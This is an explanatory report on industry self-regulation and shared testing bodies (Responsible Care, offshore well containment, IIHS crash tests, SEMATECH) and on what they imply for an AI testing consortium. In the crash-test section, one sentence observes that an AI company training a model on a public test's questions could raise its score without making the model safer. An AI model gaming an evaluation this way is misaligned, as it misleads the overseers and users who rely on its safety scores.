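In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, but the public blamed the whole chemical industry. According to King and Lenox, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, and only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

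The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade association, adopted the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and required all its members to take part. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport, customers and relations with the neighbours. However, the codes listed practices without setting required results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

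Each company decided whether to pay for its own improvements. It assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody from outside had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it often restricts how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified collective action problems as a weakness of the programme.

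King and Lenox set out to measure whether the velvet glove worked. Since 1987 American factories above a certain size have had to report their emissions of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used these reports for 1987 to 1996, from 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Their method had four steps:

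1. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, using the government's thresholds for reporting an accidental spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit. A facility's score was the gap between its actual and its expected emissions, so a dirty plant could not look good merely by being small.
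3. They averaged these scores across each firm's facilities, giving more weight to the bigger ones.
4. They compared how fast the scores of members and non-members improved from year to year, allowing for size, name recognition, how dirty the firm was to begin with, and other differences.

Members initially polluted more than other firms of their size and type. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. These traits fit two motives for joining. A company like DuPont had so much to lose from the industry's bad name that it would gain from the programme even if others did nothing. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". A heavy polluter could use membership as a kind of insurance, since it would look like the other members.

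None of King and Lenox's tests found that members improved faster than non-members, and in the main analysis members improved more slowly. The second finding is less certain. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though that test had little data to draw on because few firms joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

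The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Its progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing critics' attention to companies that had not joined.

### The industry's reply and later studies

Lenox called his findings "a black eye for the chemical industry" in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of Responsible Care, replied that the programme had changed a great deal that year, replacing its old codes with a modern management system and adding compulsory security rules with outside verification. From 2005 every member needed certification from an independent auditor. King later credited the industry, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*,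 with bringing in outside checks and a system for disciplining companies that fell short, after resisting at first. He also reported that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced their toxic waste.

Later research suggests that the original programme did much better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. The pollution findings are at least as unfavourable as those of King and Lenox. One study estimated that members' plants polluted about 16 percent more than comparable plants from 1988 to 2001. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent.

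To separate the programme's effect from the kind of firm that joins it, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran relied on the fact that firms under pressure from pollution regulators were more likely to join. This method works only if such pressure doesn't also make firms more careful about accidents, which is debatable. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15 percent assuming the same baseline. They estimated that even this smaller effect saved $180 million a year.

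An explosion destroys the company's own plant and hurts its workers, so a manager who learns a safer procedure at an association meeting has a strong reason to use it. Routine emissions, however, mostly harm the neighbours. This may be why the same programme could reduce accidents without reducing pollution. Accident prevention is closer to the $40 million case in the earlier testing-facility example, and pollution control is closer to the $10 million case.

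The outside audits have had no measurable effect so far. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. These results suggest that independent inspection may not be enough. The auditors certify that a company has a system for managing its pollution, and it can have an excellent one even if its goals are modest.

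The association, now the American Chemistry Council, says its members have had more than 2,000 such audits since 2004. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) also reports a 24 percent fall since 2017 in the most serious class of process accidents. But the figure covers only members, so it can't show whether they did better than other companies.

Responsible Care does seem to have protected its members' reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after the industry's crisis, and less once the programme existed. King and Lenox had seen the danger that a trade association could improve its industry's reputation without reducing pollution. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch don't have a similar option, because they can preserve the stock only by leaving fish in the sea.

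### Offshore oil: the Marine Well Containment Company

The oil industry had pooled its emergency equipment once before, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. That year, oil companies announced plans for a joint response organisation, which became the non-profit Marine Spill Response Corporation. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 requires owners of tankers and offshore facilities to show that they have private crews and equipment on call for a worst-case spill. Most companies meet this requirement by joining or hiring a response organisation, and commercial firms such as the National Response Corporation compete for the work.

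These organisations collect oil that is already in the water, and they had no means of stopping a leak on the deep seabed. On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed from the wellhead, about 5,000 feet down, until July 15. Much of the Marine Spill Response Corporation's available equipment was at work in the Gulf by then, according to Claims Journal's *Big Oil Companies Plan $1 Billion Gulf Containment Project* (2010). BP and its contractors improvised one containment method after another, and oil executives admitted to Congress that the industry had not been ready.

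On July 21, 2010, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell promised $1 billion for a system that could start moving within 24 hours of a blowout (ConocoPhillips, *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico*, 2010). A new non-profit, the Marine Well Containment Company, would run the system, and other oil companies could join. The most important piece is the capping stack, a heavy assembly of valves that a ship lowers onto the broken well. It can shut off the flow or, if the well might not withstand the pressure, direct the oil through pipes to ships on the surface.

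An interim version was ready in February 2011. The company's chief executive told Congress that it could handle 60,000 barrels of fluid a day at depths of up to 8,000 feet (Massey (2011), in *Testimony on “Gulf of Mexico”*). The company planned to reach 100,000 barrels a day and 10,000 feet the following year. It now has five capping stacks and processing equipment for two ships, according to ExxonMobil's *The energy industry’s joint safety venture, Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC)*.

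The four founders each agreed to provide a quarter of the initial funding and left BP out (McNulty, 2010, *Oil groups form $1bn spill response unit*). BP and five other companies joined early in 2011. All ten members had an equal share and an equal vote (Massey, 2011, *Marine Well Containment Company*). Together they had drilled about 70 percent of the Gulf's recent deepwater wells. Companies that did not want to join could pay for access one well at a time. This arrangement is a club good that outsiders can use for a fee, and a high enough fee removes the advantage of joining late.

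### Which came first, the plan or the rule?

The companies announced their plan after the government had stopped them from drilling but before it had any rule about containment equipment. The dates come mostly from the Interior Department's decisions and the company's own timeline.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 28, 2010 | The Interior Department suspends deepwater drilling for six months |
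| June 22 | A federal court blocks the suspension |
| July 12 | The department orders a new suspension, until November 30 |
| July 21 | The four oil companies announce their $1 billion plan |
| October 12 | The department lifts the suspension early, with conditions |
| November 8 | A notice tells operators how it will check their access to containment equipment |
| December 10 | The companies formally create the Marine Well Containment Company |
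| February 17, 2011 | The interim system is ready |

One of the three reasons given in the new suspension order was that the industry could not contain a deepwater blowout. In the Interior Department's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010), the secretary wrote that the pause would give companies time to develop something better, and that it was reasonable to require workable plans before new drilling began. The companies announced their plan for a $1 billion system nine days later. They could hardly have designed it in that time, so they must have started earlier, perhaps during the first suspension or while watching BP fail.

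The companies' own slides from October 2010, in the LSU Center for Energy Studies' *The Marine Well Containment System* (2010), describe the industry's initiatives as "aligned" with what the administration and Congress expected before drilling could resume. The companies also had good reasons of their own to want the equipment, because BP's costs were running into the billions, but those reasons had existed for years and nobody had built it.

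The companies' promise to supply containment equipment also helped make it possible for the government to demand access to it. The Interior Department's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* cited the $1 billion commitment as evidence of progress and required every operator to show "written and enforceable commitments" that containment equipment would be available promptly. The Interior Department (2010) added this check to its review of drilling permits in a November notice.

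A company without access to subsea containment equipment could not get a permit to drill. BOEMRE, the offshore regulator at the time, said that a lack of this equipment was the main deficiency it had found in operators' spill plans (*Approval Requirements for Activities That Involve the Use of a Subsea Blowout*). But it did not tell companies whose equipment to use. A group of mostly smaller operators, including Noble Energy and Murphy Oil, formed the competing Helix Well Containment Group (members listed in the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Cooperative Containment Groups*). Noble got its deepwater permit by relying on Helix's capping stack, as Bailey reported in *Petroleum News*, and the Norwegian company Statoil got one by relying on the Marine Well Containment Company's. The 2010 notice has since expired, but regulations adopted in 2016 contain similar requirements.

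The system's results are harder to judge than INPO's, because the Gulf has not had another blowout like Macondo. The companies have tested the equipment and practised using it. The Oil Spill Commission approved of both containment groups but thought they were preparing for "only the next Deepwater Horizon-type spill". It also thought neither was structured to keep innovating as drilling moved into new conditions (Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*).

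Containment also doesn't prevent blowouts. To help prevent them, the commission wanted the oil industry to consider a self-policing body like INPO. The *Oil & Gas Journal* found the idea intriguing but listed obstacles. Oil companies are more numerous than nuclear utilities, their rigs move, and there can be more than one right way to drill a well. They also compete, so they worry about antitrust law and about revealing secrets to each other. There are fewer AI companies than oil companies, and they don't have moving rigs, but the other obstacles apply to them at least as much.

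The commission did not trust the industry's association, the American Petroleum Institute, with the job. The institute wrote technical standards that the government often adopted as regulations, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. Industry representatives told the commission that the institute's safety standards had sunk to a level that almost any operator could meet. The institute had also spent years resisting a rule that would have required every company to have a complete safety management system. The industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute in 2011.

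### Threats and sanctions

Fear of regulation helped to create all three bodies, so it cannot explain why they turned out differently. Chemical companies created Responsible Care partly because they feared new laws after Bhopal. But a threat against a whole industry goes away once the industry looks responsible, and a company that does nothing can free ride on the better image. A sanction against an individual company is harder to escape. The NRC could shut one reactor and the Interior Department could refuse one permit, but nobody imposed a comparable sanction on Responsible Care members that ignored the codes.

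King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". Three cases are too few to prove this, and they differ in other ways. INPO covered 26 utilities around 2011, while Responsible Care had 160 firms, with many more chemical firms outside it. Regulation also protected the utilities from much of the competition that chemical companies face. King and Lenox mention both differences. The Oil Spill Commission provides some independent support. It found that, from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies worked in both places under different regulators, but workplace culture also differed, so regulation may not account for the whole gap.

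Hadfield and Freedman argue more broadly in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that private bodies have handled technical coordination well in many industries, but that every lasting example had public authority behind it. They use this argument to support their proposal that governments license private organisations to verify AI systems. The chemical industry evidence suggests caution about such schemes, because independent auditors made no measurable difference when they checked management systems instead of results.

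The oil case is the most encouraging for a shared AI testing facility. The government made permission to drill depend on access to containment equipment, and companies organised the rest within months. The government did not own the system, pay for it or choose the supplier. This was possible because an inspector can easily check whether a company has a contract for a capping stack. Checking whether a company has tested an AI model properly is harder and depends on information that the company holds. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because federal law made factories report their emissions. They wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

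## Car safety: government crash tests and the insurers' laboratory

Car testers do not need manufacturers to report anything, because they can buy a car and crash it. Two American organisations do this and publish the results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, runs the New Car Assessment Program, which gives cars one to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a non-profit laboratory that car insurers pay for. It is probably the strongest example of a shared testing facility that companies built without the state, but insurers built it, and carmakers had no part in founding it.

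### Why insurers pay for crash tests

Three associations representing 80 percent of the American car insurance market founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, according to its *Who we are*. For its first ten years it mostly supported other people's work on road safety. William Haddon, who had been the first federal highway safety chief, took over in 1969 and turned it into a research organisation. The institute opened its crash laboratory in Virginia in 1992 and began rating cars in 1995.

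Insurers pay for crashes whichever company built the car, so safer cars save them money, at least until competition forces them to lower their premiums. But an insurer that ran crash tests alone would also save its competitors money, because they insure the same models. The institute's funding rules deal with this free-rider problem fairly well. According to IIHS's *Membership*, more than 100 insurers share the budget in proportion to their premiums. Together they write 94 percent of the country's private car liability premiums, so few insurers benefit without contributing.

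Members also get a benefit that outsiders don't, which Olson would have called a selective incentive. A sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, collects claims data from insurers with about 85 percent of the market, and members can use it to see which models cost them most. New members pay only 20 percent of their full dues in the first year and reach the full amount in the fifth. This discount is the opposite of a high late-entry fee, which would discourage firms from waiting to join. IIHS can presumably afford it because nearly everyone has already joined.

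The insurers' interests have influenced what the institute tests. It began rating head restraints because neck sprains and strains are the most common injuries in American car insurance claims (IIHS, 2025). It also tests systems that prevent low-speed reversing crashes, which rarely cause serious injuries but lead to many claims. But it runs the reversing tests only when it has time, and its crash tests concentrate on the kinds of crash that kill people.

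### From a dealer's lot to a rating

IIHS buys its cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't prevent a test by refusing to supply one. David Zuby, then its chief research officer, told Jalopnik for *How Your Car Gets Crash Tested* that his staff avoid black cars with black interiors because they don't film well. A manufacturer that wants a test outside the regular schedule has to reimburse the institute for the car. After the crash, the staff usually keep the wreck for several weeks in case the manufacturer's engineers want to examine it.

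The institute's engineers look at how far the car's structure has pushed into the passenger compartment, what the sensors in the dummies recorded and how the dummies moved. Technicians put greasepaint on the dummies' heads to see what they hit, according to IIHS's *About our tests*. The engineers then rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. When a test is new, they set the rating boundaries so that at least some cars can earn the top rating, which gives other manufacturers a target they know is achievable.

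A poor rating works by putting off buyers, or by making the manufacturer expect that it will, because the company can still sell the car. An industry source told Jalopnik that a four-star car is at a disadvantage in a five-star market, but also that people buy sports cars for how they feel to drive. That account doesn't measure how buyers behave. Better evidence that ratings matter is that manufacturers spend money redesigning cars that do badly.

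### The government's programme

The government started crash-testing cars for consumers long before the insurers rated any. A 1972 law required it to tell the public how well different cars protect their occupants, and NHTSA ran its first tests for this purpose in 1978. When the agency presented results in 1979, Japanese car officials came with statements about how they were improving their vehicles, according to an organiser's account published by NRSPP, an Australian road safety programme. IIHS, the insurers' institute, began its own ratings later to fill gaps in the government's testing. The insurers built and paid for their own laboratory, but they didn't have to show that public crash ratings could work.

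Federal safety standards also set a legal minimum, and manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet it. The star ratings are separate, so a one-star car is legal. GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Enhance NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that NHTSA bought cars from dealers and paid contractors to crash them. In fiscal year 2004, the agency ran 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests on a budget of $7.7 million. Its ratings covered about 85 percent of new cars sold.

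The government crashes cars into a barrier that covers the whole width of the front, which puts the most strain on belts and airbags. IIHS uses barriers that cover only part of the front, which puts more strain on the car's structure, so the two kinds of test together give more information about a car's safety than either does alone.

IIHS can change a test at any time. NHTSA has to publish a proposal, collect and consider comments, sometimes repeat those steps, and then publish a decision that gives manufacturers time to prepare. This can leave its tests out of date. In 2004 more than 95 percent of the cars NHTSA crashed got four or five stars. GAO looked at 27 vehicles that IIHS had rated poor for side crashes and found that 21 had four or five stars from NHTSA. IIHS had hit them with a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV, while NHTSA used a lower barrier and left head injuries out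 of its side rating. In 2010, seven years after IIHS began its side tests, NHTSA added a side test that requires head protection for the driver.

The programme is still slow. In late 2024 the agency decided to rate pedestrian protection and four more driver-assistance technologies from the 2026 model year, but it later postponed the changes by a year. Claims Journal (2025) reports that a group representing nearly all major carmakers had complained that the agency hadn't published its pedestrian crash test procedures. The complaint may well have been fair, but IIHS had been rating systems that brake for pedestrians since 2019. A critic quoted in the National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* called the five-star rating a "participation trophy". Even dropping a test requires a public consultation. TÜV Rheinland's *USA* describes one on whether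 to end a rollover test. IIHS simply stopped testing roofs in 2022, when nearly every car was passing.

The delays have causes besides public ownership. Consumer Reports (2026) told Congress that NHTSA was "significantly underfunded" and supported giving the ratings programme its own office. Consultation also protects manufacturers from sudden, expensive changes. Carmakers told GAO that the European and Australian programmes, which governments and motoring clubs ran together, had sometimes given them only six months' notice of a change.

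### The small overlap test

By 2012 nearly all cars earned good ratings in IIHS's original frontal test, in which 40 percent of the car's width hits the barrier, but their drivers were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of those cars were "small overlap" crashes, in which only the front corner hits another car, a tree or a pole. The parts of a car that absorb a frontal impact are mostly in the middle half of the front end. If the impact misses them, the force goes into the wheel and suspension and can push the wheel back into the driver's footwell.

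For the new test, engineers ran cars at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that hit 25 percent of the car's width on the driver's side. They started with 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars, because such models tend to get new safety features first. Claims Journal (2012) reports that the Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good, the Infiniti G acceptable, four cars marginal, and four poor, including the Mercedes C-Class and the Audi A4. According to Automotive Fleet, Volvo had been running similar tests since the late 1980s, so at least one manufacturer had recognised the problem without a public rating.

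No law required manufacturers to change their cars, but some strengthened them within a few months and asked for another test. By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. When the programme began, only about 10 percent of cars were rated good, and 40 percent were rated poor. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that by 2023 virtually every car the institute tested was rated good.

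Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, tested whether drivers of better-rated cars were less likely to die in frontal crashes. They divided the number of drivers killed by the number involved in police-recorded frontal crashes, using data from 2012 to 2020. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, and drivers of cars rated acceptable were 11 percent less likely. The 5 percent difference for cars rated marginal was not statistically significant.

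The 12 percent covers all frontal crashes, because the federal data don't identify small overlap ones. If small overlap crashes cause about a quarter of frontal crash deaths and the whole improvement came from them, cars rated good would cut deaths in those crashes by nearly half. That calculation is rough, and cars rated good tend to have newer designs, so other improvements may explain part of the difference. The institute that designed the test also produced the study. An earlier study of its first frontal test, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), found that better-rated cars generally had lower death rates, but not in every group of vehicles. The ratings probably saved lives, though it is hard to say how many.

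### Stronger on the side that IIHS tested

The institute ran the small overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) describes a later study in which the institute's engineers ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three of the others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened.

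In IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V did about as well on the passenger's side as on the driver's side in the older 40 percent test. Countries that drive on the left run that test on right-hand-drive cars, so a manufacturer selling worldwide has to protect both sides. But only IIHS ran the small overlap test. Two cars are a small sample, but it's hard to explain the RAV4's results unless its designers were building for the tests.

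IIHS was partly responsible. Zuby said that IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to improve the driver's side first if this let them fix more models quickly. It began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars were rated good, according to AutoConnectedCar's *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles*. Most cars now pass on both sides.

The driver's side was stronger, even if the manufacturer strengthened it only for the rating. But an AI company that trains a model on the questions in a public test may get a better score without making the model safer. An AI tester would therefore have to keep some questions secret, whereas IIHS can tell manufacturers exactly how it will crash their cars.

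### A benchmarking consortium for AI

*The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) proposed an AI testing body modelled on IIHS. Frazier argued that AI companies hold nearly all the information a regulator would need to judge their models. The consortium would keep developing tests of what models can do, track AI's effects on society, and publish results that ordinary people could understand. It would not write rules, so Frazier expected it to be cheaper and less controversial than a new regulator.

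He concluded from the insurers' laboratory that the consortium would need tests that keep up with the product, expert staff, and enough public trust to contradict companies and officials. He thought hiring would be difficult, because AI companies offer high salaries and the best equipment, and that the consortium might have to begin by "fighting money with money". He left open whether the consortium should be public, private or a mixture.

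Frazier suggested three sources of funding: AI insurers, if such a market formed; a trust set up by the largest AI companies, like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board; or an arrangement like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's, which gets its money through the Federal Reserve instead of annual votes in Congress. Only the insurers would resemble the funders of IIHS. The companies being tested would fund the trust, though they might find it hard to take the money back. The third option is public funding with some protection from politicians.

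### Who would stand where the insurers stand?

An AI version of IIHS would require more than a few AI insurance policies. Insurers would have to bear enough of the cost of AI failures that safer models would save them more than the tests cost. Courts would also have to hold someone liable for the harm, since a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes.

Car insurers can also sort their claims by car model, because they know which car was in each crash. But a company hacked with the help of an AI model may never learn which one the hacker used. Insurers that cover businesses against cyberattacks may be the closest equivalent to car insurers, because they pay claims regardless of which AI model the attacker used. They could therefore have a reason to fund tests of how much AI models help hackers.

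Insurance is less promising for the worst disasters. If a policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer saves no more by preventing a $50 billion catastrophe than by preventing a $100 million accident, because others bear the remaining loss. Insurers might therefore pay for tests of common, moderately expensive failures but not for tests of the rarest and most harmful ones.

### Buying a product that the seller still controls

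IIHS generally tests cars that are already on sale, so the first buyers may drive a new model before anyone has rated it. This is tolerable for cars because one crash kills only a few people and the same design stays on sale for years. An AI model that could help someone make a weapon might cause harm before an outside tester finishes. Testing it before release requires the company's permission or a legal power to demand access.

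IIHS buys cars from dealers and can take them apart. A tester who subscribes to an AI service has less access, even after the model is released, because the tester can only send questions to the company's computers and get answers back, and the company can close the account. Models whose weights anyone can download are the exception, since a tester can keep a copy and examine it without the developer's help.

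### A rating for a product that changes every month

Car ratings last because car designs change slowly. NHTSA carries a rating over to the next year if the model has had no significant changes. When a manufacturer strengthens a car partway through a year, IIHS publishes a rating that applies only to cars built after the change. NHTSA likewise specified the "later release" 2026 Tesla Model Y when it announced the first vehicle to pass its new driver-assistance tests.

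AI testers could do the same by rating a numbered version of a model, but the company would have to keep that version unchanged or announce every change. The same model can also behave differently with different settings or safety filters. Car testers have a similar but smaller problem with headlights, which IIHS may rate good on the expensive version of a car and poor on the cheap one.

Repeating an automated AI test costs far less than wrecking another car, so these tests can still be practical when models are updated often. Tests that need human experts are harder to repeat. If specialists spend six weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model and the company releases a new version every month, the version they tested will always have been replaced by the time they finish.

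## SEMATECH: a chip research consortium half paid for by government

In 1987, fourteen American chip and computer companies, many of them competitors, founded a research consortium called SEMATECH (for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"). The federal government paid about half of its costs for its first eight years. The companies then continued it without the subsidy, which offers some evidence on whether they had needed it.

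### Why rivals joined, and on what terms

Japan overtook the United States as the leading producer of semiconductors in 1985, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* explains that many people in both countries partly credited Japan's joint research projects of the late 1970s. The Pentagon also worried that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. In December 1987, four months after the companies founded SEMATECH, Congress authorised the Defense Department to match their contributions, with expected funding of $100 million a year for five years.

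Each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. A company with sales of $50 million paid 2 percent, and one with sales of $3 billion paid half a percent. Every member had one vote on the board. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supervised the federal money, attended board meetings but had no vote. The federal money came as grants rather than contracts with fixed targets, which let the members change their plans easily, according to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*.

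The founders also tried to prevent free riding. A company that joined late had to pay dues for every year since the start, and a supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. In 1991 the members replaced the one-year ban with a right to order and receive new machines first, because the suppliers needed other customers to survive. The board also agreed in principle to drop the back dues after 1992, though no serious applicant had tested that requirement, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992).

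### What the 1984 act changed

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by showing that they did some good. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Companies that wanted to do research together could not be sure which standard a court would apply, and a company that lost an antitrust case normally had to pay three times the damage.

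The *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* required courts to judge joint research ventures under antitrust law's rule of reason. If the companies told the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission who they were and what they planned within 90 days of signing their agreement, they would owe a successful plaintiff only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times that loss. They could also recover their own legal fees if the lawsuit was frivolous.

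The act gave no immunity, and it did not protect the agreements that worry antitrust lawyers most. Members of a research venture still could not exchange prices and sales figures that the research did not require, or agree on what each would produce. SEMATECH avoided such agreements. It could not sell chips, and its members remained free to do any research they liked on their own. The Justice Department notes that Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004.

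### A factory that sold nothing

SEMATECH built a chip factory in Austin, Texas, to test new machines and production methods. Member companies lent it about 220 of its 400 technical staff, engineers who stayed for 6 to 30 months and then took what they had learned back to their employers. Without the factory, each company would have had to buy and test much of the same equipment separately.

The engineers worked towards thinner circuit lines, because thinner lines fit more circuits on a chip. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) describes a plan to make two kinds of memory chip with 0.8-micron lines at factory scale in 1989, follow with work on 0.5-micron lines in 1990, and reach 0.35 microns by the end of 1992.

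The companies also shared information, and several found that they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with the same problems. In a practice called blind benchmarking, members submitted about 50 measures of their performance, and each could recognise only its own numbers in the results. One company discovered that it paid more for electricity than any other member and used the figures to negotiate a lower rate.

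SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget in-house. In 1989, however, an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. Those suppliers might not survive the loss of business, and chip makers did not want to depend on Japanese ones. SEMATECH therefore moved money from production methods to contracts with equipment makers. By 1991 about 48 percent of its budget paid for outside research, and its factory was running at about 60 percent of capacity. GAO thought a cheaper facility for testing individual machines might have been enough from the start.

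One supplier, GCA, made steppers, the machines that print circuit patterns onto chips. In July 1992 GAO reported that GCA and another American company had closed the technology gap with Japan. But GCA later shut down despite a $75 million investment by SEMATECH. CSIS calls this perhaps the consortium's biggest failure.

### Did members share more or commit more?

In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) studied how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending. They considered two hypotheses, which could both be partly true.

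According to the "commitment" hypothesis, companies do too little research that benefits their competitors as well as themselves, so SEMATECH's members commit to doing more of it together. Their total research spending should therefore rise, though by no more than their dues of about $100 million a year. Companies are still tempted to free ride, because they need not join and can leave with two years' notice. Under this hypothesis, the subsidy is crucial to holding the group together.

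The "sharing" hypothesis says that the companies were already doing the research, but each was doing the same work separately. By doing it once and sharing the results, they can learn as much for less money. Irwin and Klenow wrote this as

effective research = own research + θ × (members' dues + government match),

where θ measures how well a dollar of SEMATECH's research replaces a dollar of the member's own. Suppose fourteen equal members each pay 1 percent of their sales and the government doubles it. The common budget is then 28 percent of one member's sales. If θ is 0.1, SEMATECH does the work of research worth 2.8 percent of each member's sales. The member can cut its own research by that amount, pay its 1 percent in dues and spend 1.8 percent less in total.

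Irwin and Klenow took company accounts from the Compustat database for 1970 to 1993. They had 71 American semiconductor firms that reported research spending, including six of the fourteen members, and 689 annual observations. The simple averages already suggest that SEMATECH did not raise its members' spending:

| Research spending as a share of sales | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
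| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% |

But the non-members were not the same companies throughout, and the new ones may have been more research-intensive than those they replaced. Irwin and Klenow therefore ran a regression that compared each firm with its own past, controlling for the firm's age, its research spending in the previous year and anything that affected the whole industry in a given year. Membership was associated with a fall in research spending of 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. Using 1.4 percent as a typical figure, they calculated that members would have spent about $300 million more on research in 1991 without SEMATECH. On that estimate, SEMATECH reduced the total research spending of all the firms in the sample by 9 percent.

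Members' profits rose relative to those of non-members, which also fits the sharing hypothesis. The effect on investment was not statistically significant, and the productivity results were too noisy to be informative. The method only compared members with non-members, so it would miss any benefit SEMATECH brought to both. Companies also chose whether to join, and an attempt to correct for this using firm size did not work well.

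### Saved duplication or wasted subsidy?

If the estimate is right, members got the same knowledge for $300 million less a year, which is good for everyone. But it also suggests that they did not need the government's money. They saved the $300 million after paying their dues, so they could have paid the government's $100 million too and still saved $200 million. This corresponds to the $40 million case in the earlier testing-facility example, in which firms gain enough to pay for the facility themselves. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the sharing hypothesis gives no reason for a subsidy. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* contrasted their paper with GAO's favourable verdict on SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow themselves were more careful, and wrote that judging the benefit to society would take much more detailed evidence.

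Flamm and Wang think the inference fails even if spending did fall. Companies that commit jointly to research may spend less when little of the benefit leaks to competitors, so a fall does not rule out commitment. Sharing research can also increase spending. Suppose two companies must finish the same preliminary projects before each can develop its own product, and neither product is worth the full cost. If they split the preliminary work, both products may become worth developing, and the companies would start research they would otherwise have skipped. A subsidy can also make sense even when nothing leaks to competitors, because an inventor usually can't charge each user what the invention is worth to that user.

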